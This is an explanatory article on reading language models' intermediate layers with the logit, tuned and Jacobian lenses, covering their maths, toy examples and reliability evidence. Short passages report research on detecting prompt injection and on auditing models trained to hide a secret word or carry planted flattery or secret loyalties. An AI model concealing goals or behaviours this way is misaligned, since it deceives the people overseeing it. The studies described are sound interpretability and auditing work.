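# Reading a language model's intermediate layers as words: the logit lens, fitted lenses, and their reliability on other text and other models

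## What does it mean to read words out of a model's middle layers?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. A lens is a fixed calculation that converts one of these lists into a ranking of vocabulary words. At layer 20, for example, a person can use a lens to read "horn, jazz, trumpet" instead of a few thousand decimals.

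Researchers use lenses to follow how a prediction takes shape and to look for information that is present in a model but missing from its answer. The oldest and simplest is the logit lens, which dates from 2020 and reuses the model's output layer. Two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, first multiply the middle layer's numbers by a matrix estimated from a body of text. For the tuned lens, researchers train the matrix to reproduce the model's final prediction; for the Jacobian lens, they compute it from the average effect of a middle layer on the last layer. All three lenses return words for any numbers they are given, and meaningless output looks just as clear as meaningful output.

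### From tokens to scores

A model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and presents a browser tool that makes lens readings available to non-experts. The model first maps each token to a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, d is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

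The vector that a model holds at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, written h_ℓ for layer ℓ. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the state that came in:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + update_ℓ

Two components produce the update. Attention brings in information from hidden states at earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the state at its own position. Because layers add to the state and never replace it, the hidden state at any depth equals the original token vector plus every update so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this decomposition as central to this kind of research in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The sequence of hidden states across the layers is called the residual stream.

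After the last layer come three more steps. Final normalisation rescales the state to a standard size. In GPT-2 this means subtracting the mean of the 1,600 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift to each one. Then comes the unembedding, W_U, a matrix with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in its row by the matching number in the state and adds up the products. The resulting scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

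probability of token v = exp(logit of v) / sum over all tokens w of exp(logit of w)

A higher logit always gives a higher probability, so softmax doesn't change the ranking of tokens. The model runs these steps at every position in the text, so it predicts the next token after each word of the prompt as well as at the end.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same closing steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

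logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. The formula is the same at every layer. Layers only add to a vector of length d, so every hidden state has length d and the unembedding can be applied to any of them. At the last layer the formula gives the model's actual output, which is an easy way to check the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, ran that check on every prompt.

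Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) give a second, equivalent way to write this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The model's output is softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + all later updates)), and the logit lens sets the later updates to zero. A reading at layer 20 is therefore exactly the prediction the model would make if every later layer contributed nothing. This doesn't establish whether that prediction shows what layer 20 contains.

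The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it with GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The results were shown in a grid with one column per token, one row per layer and the top-ranked word in each cell. Early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better candidates, often close to the final distribution well before the last layer. After "an aut", the top candidate was "oreceptor" at one stage, before later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". The lens also tracked the model's prediction when it was wrong. After "model with 175", the top candidate was "million" for a while and finally a comma, but the real text has "billion".

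After a single layer, the decoded distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input word, which was nearly invisible. nostalgebraist later softened this finding, noting that the input word often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Copying also showed up surprisingly late in a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word rose to the top only in the very last layers.

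The method also works on parts of a layer. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, gave GPT-2 the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" and decoded the states before and after one attention step. The probability of "Tokyo" rose from below 1% to 25%. Attention consists of several parallel units called heads. Of the two heads with the largest outputs, one decoded to "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other to "cities".

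The logit lens relies on a model's layers using similar coordinates, which nothing guarantees. nostalgebraist pointed out that one could build a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors by some arbitrary amount at every layer. Its output would be the same, but the logit lens would return nonsense. Two features of training make shared coordinates more likely. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so it can leave a coordinate unchanged by adding zero, and a penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

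### A model with two numbers and three words

A toy model illustrates the assumption. Each hidden state has two numbers, the vocabulary has three words, and there is no normalisation. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "Mars" and (−1, −1) for "the". Suppose we prompt the model for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The hidden state at a middle layer is (0, 2), and the later layers add (2, −2), so the final state is (2, 0).

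| Token | Unembedding row | Logit from middle state (0, 2) | Probability | Logit from final state (2, 0) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 0 | 11.7% | 2 | 86.7% |
| Mars | (0, 1) | 2 | 86.7% | 0 | 11.7% |
| the | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1.6% | −2 | 1.6% |

The model answers "red". The logit lens, applied to the middle state, puts "Mars" first with 86.7%.

Every figure in the table would be the same under two different explanations of why the middle layer reads as "Mars". The model may have identified the planet and be about to look up its colour. In that case the second number tracks Mars at the middle layer just as it does at the last one, and "Mars" is a correct reading of an intermediate concept. An intermediate concept is something the model must work out on the way to an answer and that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Alternatively, the middle layer may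 keep its two numbers in the opposite order, so that the second number already stands for red and the later layers only swap the two. "Mars" then appears only because the state was multiplied by a matrix meant for a different layer.

The logit lens assumes the first case, in which representations use the same coordinates in all layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe it this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. In a real model, the coordinates can differ between layers in many more ways than a swap. According to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software library, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer".

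### Measuring the distance from the output

Researchers usually first assess a lens by comparing its readings with the model's final output, and the same few measures appear throughout the literature.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole probability distributions. With p for the model's final distribution and q for the lens's,

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

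KL(p ‖ q) is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. In the toy model, the reading at the middle layer is about 2.2 bits from the output. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ.

A token's rank is its position when all tokens are sorted by logit from highest to lowest. "Red" has rank 2 in the middle-layer reading above. A rank is only meaningful relative to the size of the vocabulary. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses the logit lens as a baseline alongside the Jacobian lens, checks whether a concept falls within the top 100 tokens. This is the top 0.04 to 0.08% of vocabularies that range from 128,256 to 262,144 tokens.

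Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the lens and the model rank the same token first. Some work reports the complement, which Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, call the "decision flip rate". It is the percentage of top tokens at a layer that differ from the model's final choice. They decoded the layers with a tuned lens because they consider direct unembedding unreliable at middle layers. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model made for interpretability research, about 80% of the very common words ranked first at layer 1 were no longer first at the final layer. A related measure counts the tokens shared by two lists of top tokens, as Katz and Belinkov do with the top 50.

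These measures can disagree. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to models of protein sequences. Agreement with the final prediction was often fairly high from the early layers on, while KL divergence stayed flat at first and fell clearly only towards the end. The leading candidates were in place long before their probabilities approached their final values. All of these measures also take the model's output as the standard, so in the toy model "Mars" scores badly on every one of them, even in the case where it correctly describes what the middle layer holds.

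### How the shared coordinates failed, 2021 to 2023

The classic evidence against the logit lens is old and comes from models that were small even by 2023 standards, but it still explains why researchers developed the later lenses.

In 2021, nostalgebraist reported that the logit lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. A variant that kept the model's last layer in the calculation helped somewhat, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B it still produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues later found that the lens also failed on BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and on the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT. In both models, the top-ranked word was often the input token itself in more than half the layers, nearly the reverse of what GPT-2 had shown. Someone who interpreted these results as they would GPT-2's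 would wrongly conclude that BLOOM was about to repeat its input at every step.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the drift directly. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across a large sample of text. If two layers used the same coordinates in the same way, their matrices should be similar. Layer 4 introduced two outlier dimensions large enough to dominate the comparison. With those removed, the matrices grew steadily less similar the further apart the layers were. The final layer often differed sharply even from those just before it. This is a particular problem for the logit lens, because the unembedding is designed only for the final layer's coordinates.

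They also found that the lens is biased towards particular tokens. They averaged the lens's distribution over a large sample of text, averaged the model's output over the same sample, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. A bias of that size undermines the idea that successive readings show a model updating its beliefs. A rational forecaster's estimates should not move in a predictable direction, but someone who knew which tokens the lens underrates could predict that their probabilities would tend to rise by the final output. A word that appears in many successive readings may therefore be there because of the lens's bias.

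A lens with low bias can still be wrong about the model's output. If the toy model's middle layer stores its two numbers in swapped order, the lens gets the output wrong at every position. But if half of all positions end in "red" and half in "Mars", the lens and the model both give each word 49% on average, so the measured bias is zero.

The logit lens can give poor readings partly because it sets the later layers' updates to zero. This would be harmless if those updates averaged to zero. But if the later layers add roughly the same large vector on every input, omitting it leaves a state unlike anything the unembedding received in training. Belrose and colleagues addressed this with the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer.

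Bias may also explain one of the best-known logit-lens findings. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues reported that when a model translates from French into Chinese, its middle layers decode to English. One explanation is that the model works through English internally. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the notes for a university course on interpretability, suggests another explanation, which is that a model trained mostly on English may have an unembedding that sends almost any vector towards English tokens. Logit-lens readings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

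### The logit lens in 2025 and 2026

Despite these problems, researchers still try the logit lens first because it needs no training or fitting text and runs on any open model in minutes. They now tend to use it in late layers or for narrow questions, and some check its readings against other evidence. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches the method but warns that readings may be noisy in early layers.

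*Semantic Gravity Wells* is typical of the late-layer work. It tracks the probability of a forbidden word through a model with 28 layers. That probability stays near zero in every condition up to layer 21, and the runs separate between layers 22 and 27. When the model avoids the word as instructed, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls; when it doesn't, the probability keeps rising. This late divergence is reliable because the readings are close to the output, which can be checked directly. The near-zero readings in earlier layers are harder to interpret. The paper takes them to mean that the model has not yet settled on any word, but the logit lens would give the same readings if the word were already represented in other coordinates.

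Other studies use the lens similarly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to find the depth at which a wrong letter count overtakes the correct one. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracks the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the other answers at each layer. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines a web-browsing agent that tries to click on buttons that do not exist. In the failed attempts, the lens readings converge on generic labels such as "Search" and "Enter" by layers 21 to 27, and at layer 24 the Chinese word for "search" commonly ranks first, ahead of the English one. So when a model passes through another language in its intermediate layers, that language is not always English, although this result is little evidence about Wendler and colleagues' case because the model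 and its training data are different.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested the logit lens before relying on it to judge, at each step of a model's written reasoning, whether the hidden state already favoured the correct answer. At the final layer, the lens matched the model's actual output token more than 99% of the time, as expected by construction. In four combinations of model and benchmark, it gave the same yes-or-no judgement as a tuned lens in at least 99.2% of cases. It agreed less often with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model put its content into words. The two agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth, and in the rest Patchscopes detected the answer where the logit lens did not. The lens's errors on this task were therefore almost all failures to detect the answer.

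*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly found that replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made no significant difference on yes-or-no questions, though the check used a single random seed. Both results are reassuring about narrow questions, but a person who scans the top twenty tokens for anything that seems meaningful is exposed to errors anywhere in the vocabulary.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, but a largely automated search based on the logit lens recovered it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such searches. A model has to represent a secret to act on it, so a reading from the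 middle layers may reveal what is suppressed in the output.

The same lens was much less useful in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI investigator try to identify each model's behaviour. One version of the investigator received logit-lens readings from layer 50 on 50 generic prompts. These were limited to positions where the KL divergence between the reading and the final output exceeded a threshold, since a reading that matches the output adds no information. The readings gave little benefit on any type of model. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised that to 58.0%. One likely reason the lens worked better on Taboo is that a secret word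 is an entry in the vocabulary, while no single token reveals a disposition to flatter. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators had trouble telling signal from noise in their tools' output.

People have the same trouble. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. To see whether gender stereotypes turn up in the middle layers, one student wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result was striking, but the student could not see how to draw a firm conclusion from it about the model's general behavior.

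## How does a trained affine lens work?

The tuned lens corrects each layer's hidden state before the unembedding turns it into token scores. Belrose and colleagues keep the language model's weights frozen and train one small affine map per layer, which multiplies the state by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. They call this map a translator because it converts the state from that layer's coordinates into those of the last layer.

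They derive it from the logit lens in two steps. Their first change is to replace the later updates with a constant vector b_ℓ instead of zero, with a separate vector for each layer ℓ. Their second is to multiply the state by a matrix A_ℓ, which can undo the drift in coordinates between layers:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The lens uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding W_U. If A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

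In the largest GPT-2, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers, so A_ℓ has 2.56 million entries. An alternative is to train a new unembedding for every layer, each with about 80 million entries. Belrose and colleagues found that this needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

### Repairing the toy model

In the toy model, the middle state (0, 2) reads as "Mars" and the final state (2, 0) reads as "red". Suppose that the later layers do nothing except turn every state clockwise by 90 degrees. The following matrix has the same effect:

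A = [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ]

It sends any state (x, y) to (y, −x), so (0, 2) becomes (2, 0). The lens now gives "red" a probability of 86.7%, the same as the model does, and the KL divergence falls from about 2.2 bits to zero.

One prompt is not enough to find this rotation matrix. A matrix that swaps the two numbers also turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), but for a middle state of (2, 0), the swap gives "Mars" and the rotation gives "the". A real translator has millions of entries, so fitting one requires hidden states from a large amount of text.

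The bias b accounts for any constant vector the later layers add on every input. The matrix A can't do this, because a matrix always sends the zero vector to zero. Suppose the toy model's later layers rotate the state and then always add (1, 1). The final state is now (3, 1), and the model assigns "the" a probability of 0.08%. With the rotation alone, the lens still assigns it 1.6%, about twenty times the model's figure, and it overestimates "the" relative to the other two words by the same factor at every position. Setting b to (1, 1) removes the error.

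### Training the translators

Training adjusts each layer's translator, A_ℓ and b_ℓ, to minimise the average of KL(p ‖ q_ℓ), where p is the model's final distribution and q_ℓ is the lens's distribution at layer ℓ. The frozen model processes a batch of text to produce the hidden states and final distributions, and an optimiser then updates each translator to reduce the divergence. Each translator has its own loss, so an error at layer 10 has no effect on the lens at layer 20.

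The lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution, not the word that actually comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for finding information beyond what the model has learned. The target also gives a richer training signal, because each position supplies probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Where possible, the lenses were trained on held-out text from the same source as the model's pretraining data. For Pythia, this was the validation set of the Pile, a large public text collection. The lenses for GPT-2 and BLOOM were also trained on the Pile, because those models have no public validation sets. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. Every translator started as the identity, so each lens was the same as the logit lens before training.

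The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA families. The largest was GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

Researchers still use this recipe with few changes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) copied all of its settings. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) doubled the number of steps and trained lenses for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Training took up to four days. Losses on training text and held-out text were nearly equal, so the lenses had not simply memorised their training examples.

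Size is a bigger obstacle for the largest models, because the number of entries in a lens's full matrix grows with the square of the hidden state's length. According to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), putting such lenses at several points in every layer of Llama-3-405B would take more than 200 billion parameters. The paper replaces each full matrix with a low-rank one, the product of two much thinner matrices.

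### Gains over the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses on 16.4 million tokens per model. One of their measures was perplexity, which is lower when a distribution predicts the real next token better. A perplexity of 20 means the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the depth of every Pythia model and of GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between models. Its perplexity also tended to fall smoothly from layer to layer.

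The two lenses differed most on the models where the logit lens had failed. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gives plausible words well before layer 21, where the logit lens's output first becomes readable. The tuned lens is also much less biased towards particular tokens throughout the network, while the logit lens stays biased until the end. Both lenses kept GPT-Neo's last layer in the calculation, so the improvement comes from the translators.

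Training starts from the logit lens and minimises divergence from the output, so the trained lens is almost guaranteed to have lower divergence than the logit lens. A more informative check is to use one layer's translator on another layer. In Pythia 12B, translators usually performed only slightly worse on neighbouring layers, and the drop in performance grew as the layers' covariance matrices became less similar (rank correlation −0.78). This is expected if the translators correct for the drift in coordinates.

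One can also check a lens against the model's training history, since questions that the model learned late should need more layers. For each of several thousand test questions, one counts the layers needed before the lens's top-ranked answer stops changing, and finds how late in training Pythia 12B's own answer stopped changing. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation between these two measures than the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

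Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, an attack in which inserted text tells a model to ignore its instructions. They recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across the layers of Pythia 12B, and trained outlier detectors on normal prompts only. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and worse on most tasks with the logit lens. But a simpler detector, which measured the distance between a middle layer's hidden state and the normal ones, was also perfect on those five tasks and clearly better than the tuned lens on a sixth. Detecting this attack therefore did not require turning hidden states into words.

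### Other ways to fit the map

A cheaper approach ignores the vocabulary during fitting and predicts the final hidden state directly. Ridge regression chooses the matrix A that minimises

sum over examples of ‖A h_ℓ − h_L‖² + λ‖A‖²

Here h_L is the final hidden state and λ sets a penalty on large entries. If the columns of X are the middle states and the columns of Y are the final states, the solution is

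A = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A computer can evaluate this in one pass, without the repeated small steps of tuned-lens training. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), which uses ridge regression for a different purpose, points out that the penalty also guarantees a unique solution.

The penalty matters most in directions along which the middle states barely vary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which fits ridge maps between two different models, notes that a small λ lets the fit amplify these directions and a large λ suppresses the amplification. With λ = 10, for example, a direction keeps 99% of its unpenalised coefficient if its squared values sum to 1,000, but only 9% if they sum to 1.

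Ridge regression also penalises errors in the final state according to their size, even when they hardly change any word's score. A few outlier dimensions with very large values can therefore dominate the fit. KL divergence penalises an error only if it changes the predicted probabilities.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted similar maps with no penalty and no bias. They took the hidden states at one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and fitted a matrix for every pair of layers. In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the mapped state, used in place of the final state, gave the same top word as the model 28 to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the agreement rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than when reading the state directly.

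They also tried BERT, an older model that fills in a hidden word in a sentence. A person judged whether the top five words at each layer made grammatical sense in the sentence. With the fitted maps, 85.4% of readings were plausible, compared with 52.8% without them. The maps therefore produce more sensible words as well as better scores, although a grammatical word can still misrepresent what a layer holds.

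Linear shortcuts can also save computation, since a program can stop at an intermediate layer and use the shortcut's output in place of the final state. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) made the shortcuts smaller by passing the state through a bottleneck with 1% of its width, which takes about 2% as many parameters as a full matrix.

A hidden state may also contain information about words beyond the next one. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested this in GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". They trained a linear map from the state at "in" to the final-layer state one position later, at "New", which should decode to "York".

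The researchers got their best result with a trained prompt instead of this linear map. They inserted the hidden state into a separate run of the model, after ten trained vectors that served as the prompt, and let the remaining layers process it. At the best layer, this gave the correct later token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for guessing from the preceding word alone. The linear maps did considerably worse than the trained prompts, so a single matrix can miss information that the model's own layers can extract. However, the remaining layers may also compute part of the answer themselves, so the 48% does not show how much the original state already held. The test included only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

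### What the training objective rewards

A tuned lens can bring its reading closer to the model's output by using any pattern in the hidden state that helps predict that output. The training loss does not depend on whether the model itself uses the pattern in the same way, or at all.

Training the lens causes a problem when "Mars" is a correct reading of the toy model's middle state. The training target is still "red", so training produces a matrix that turns the Mars direction into the red direction. The lens then does the lookup itself, and the rotation that corrected a misreading earlier now replaces a correct reading with a prediction of the answer. Barez and colleagues accordingly describe the tuned lens as a guide to what a model is likely to predict, not to what it is computing.

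Something similar can happen in the earliest layers, where the hidden state still strongly reflects the input word. Because "Angeles" often follows "Los", the matrix can learn in training to map the hidden state for "Los" to "Angeles". The lens may then show "Angeles" at a layer where the model has not yet computed that prediction.

Training a lens to match the model's own output limits the problem somewhat, because the training doesn't reward the lens for improving on the model's predictions. The lens can still compute those predictions differently from the model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead used artificial sequences for which the true next-token probabilities are known, and trained tuned lenses to match those probabilities. This suited its aim of testing whether useful structure exists in the hidden states, but the paper acknowledges that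 such a lens may reveal mechanisms the model does not use.

Evidence from ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states, suggests that this concern is real. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into features and ranked them by how much a probe relied on each and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Many of the features the probe used therefore had little effect on the answer.

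### Causal basis extraction

To test whether the tuned lens has this fault, Belrose and colleagues designed a method called causal basis extraction. They find the directions in the hidden state that the lens depends on most, then remove those directions from the model and check whether its output changes too.

A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product h·v measures how far the state h extends along it. To remove the direction, one replaces that amount with its average over the dataset, m:

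h′ = h + (m − h·v) v

Setting h·v to zero would be simpler, but it could push the state far outside its normal range. For example, if h·v is always close to 50, it carries almost no information about the input, yet setting it to zero might ruin the prediction.

The influence of v on the lens is the average KL divergence between the lens's readings before and after v is removed. An optimiser searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. To measure each direction's influence on the model, the researchers removed that direction from the model's hidden states at that layer, at every position in the text, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They then calculated the KL divergence between the model's original and altered outputs.

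At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly. This agreement is considerably better than that found for probes in *Decodability is Not Causality*, perhaps because the tuned lens and the model have the same target and unembedding.

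Every direction had an effect of at least 0.002 bits on the model, even those that hardly affected the lens. One likely reason is that a hidden state also supplies information to later positions through attention. The lens can ignore that information because it is trained only on the prediction at the state's own position.

A direction could strongly affect both the lens's and the model's output distributions but change them in different ways, so Belrose and colleagues also compared the changes. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's values along the ten most influential directions at each layer with values from a different, randomly chosen input. The two distributions changed in more similar ways at later layers, and the similarity was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at all layers.

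These results support the claim that the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses, but they do not show when the model uses it. In the toy model, removing the Mars direction would change both the tuned lens's prediction of "red" and the model's, even though the middle layer had computed only the planet and not yet its color.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a practical drawback to the extra matrix. It used lenses to choose the layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to push the output towards a concept. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the tuned lens gave much higher scores than the logit lens in some middle layers, but the layer it chose worked only for geography, one of several categories of fact. The paper attributes this to the logit lens measuring exactly what steering acts on.

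### Tuned lenses in recent studies

Recent studies often use tuned lenses to follow predictions through a model, but training the lens sometimes makes little difference. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to judge from lens readings whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. On three Llama models, the classifiers were right 77.5 to 77.9% of the time with the tuned lens and 77.6 to 78.2% with the logit lens. The classifiers could learn to interpret the logit lens's distorted readings, so they had less need for the tuned lens's correction.

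The choice of lens matters far more when people read the top words themselves. Gupta and colleagues found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top word was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, while only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten. The logit lens instead produced mostly rare tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens and conclude that models begin with statistical guesses, which later layers refine.

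They checked whether the training loss might have caused this pattern, since common words contribute more to the loss. They trained a new lens with "the" weighted a thousand times less in the loss, but "the" was still the second most frequent top word in early layers. They also found that the tuned lens's average probabilities for common words matched the model's.

The checks make a simple fault in the lens less likely, but they don't show whether the model is already predicting the next word at an early layer. If an early hidden state contains little information about the next word, the best the lens can do is output the overall word frequencies. It would then rank a common word first almost every time, and its probabilities would still be right on average. The lens would therefore give the same readings even if the first layer had made no prediction.

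Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence for their account of multiple-choice questions. With the tuned lens, the valid options (A, B, C and D) rise to the top ranks by the middle layers, and later layers determine which one the model outputs. To test this without a lens, they inserted the hidden state from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

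In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the tuned lens placed the switch too late because, on the positive-or-negative task, it kept ranking "neutral", which was not one of the options, among the top words.

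## How does the Jacobian lens work?

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it uses one matrix per layer, but researchers compute these matrices instead of training them. Each matrix describes how a small change at its layer would change the last layer, averaged over many texts.

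### What a Jacobian records

A Jacobian is a table of how sensitive each output of a function is to each input. For a function that takes d numbers and returns d numbers, the table has d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed.

In the toy model, the later layers turn a state (x, y) into (y, −x). Raising y by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.01 and leaves the second alone, so the second column of the table is (1, 0). Raising x by 0.01 lowers the second output by 0.01 and leaves the first alone, so the first column is (0, −1). The Jacobian is therefore

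J = [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ]

This is the same rotation matrix that corrected the toy model's readings earlier, and finding it took two small nudges. The table is the same for every state because the toy model's later layers are linear. A real model's layers are nonlinear, so a Jacobian describes them only near the state and prompt for which it was computed.

### From Jacobian to lens

Suppose we change the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers at that position, and attention also carries it to later positions, but never to earlier ones. At each position t′ from t onwards, the final state shifts by approximately K(t, t′) δ, where

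K(t, t′) = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The lens uses the average of these Jacobians:

J_ℓ = average of K(t, t′) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix I, this is the logit lens, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out. Since the final state at position t is h_ℓ plus all later updates,

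K(t, t) = I + ∂(later updates) / ∂h_ℓ

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens includes the second term and the effects on later positions. The two lenses are identical at the last layer because there are no later updates.

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no bias vector to correct for a vector that the later layers add on every input. The Jacobian lens is computed from derivatives, which don't change when a constant is added.

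Each vocabulary token has its own direction in the hidden state under this lens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, show this for models whose final normalisation only rescales the state. Normalisation then divides every logit by the same positive number, so the ranking depends only on the dot product of h_ℓ with

d(w) = J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w

where u_w is the token's row in the unembedding and Γ holds the learned scales of the normalisation. A token ranks highly when the hidden state extends far along its direction. Researchers can also remove or exchange these directions inside the model to see whether its answer changes.

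### Fitting the matrices

Anthropic's default fitting corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to pretraining data. For each sequence, a program runs the model forwards once and stores every hidden state. It then runs d backward passes, one for each number in the final hidden state. Backward passes are normally used in training to calculate how each part of a network affects the error. Here, each pass starts from one of the d numbers, summed over all positions, and gives the derivative of that sum with respect to every stored hidden state. Averaging these derivatives over positions gives one row of each layer's matrix, so after d passes every layer has a complete matrix. The program then averages each layer's matrices entry by entry over all 1,000 sequences.

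For a model as wide as the largest GPT-2, where d is 1,600, this takes 1.6 million backward passes, which the program can run in batches. The corpus has 128,000 tokens, about 500 times fewer than Belrose and colleagues used for each tuned lens. But every token goes through 1,600 backward passes, so the method needs less text but not necessarily less computation. A smaller corpus needs proportionally fewer passes. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, estimates 10 × d backward passes for a fit on ten prompts and describes this as feasible even on frontier models. Once the matrices exist, a reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

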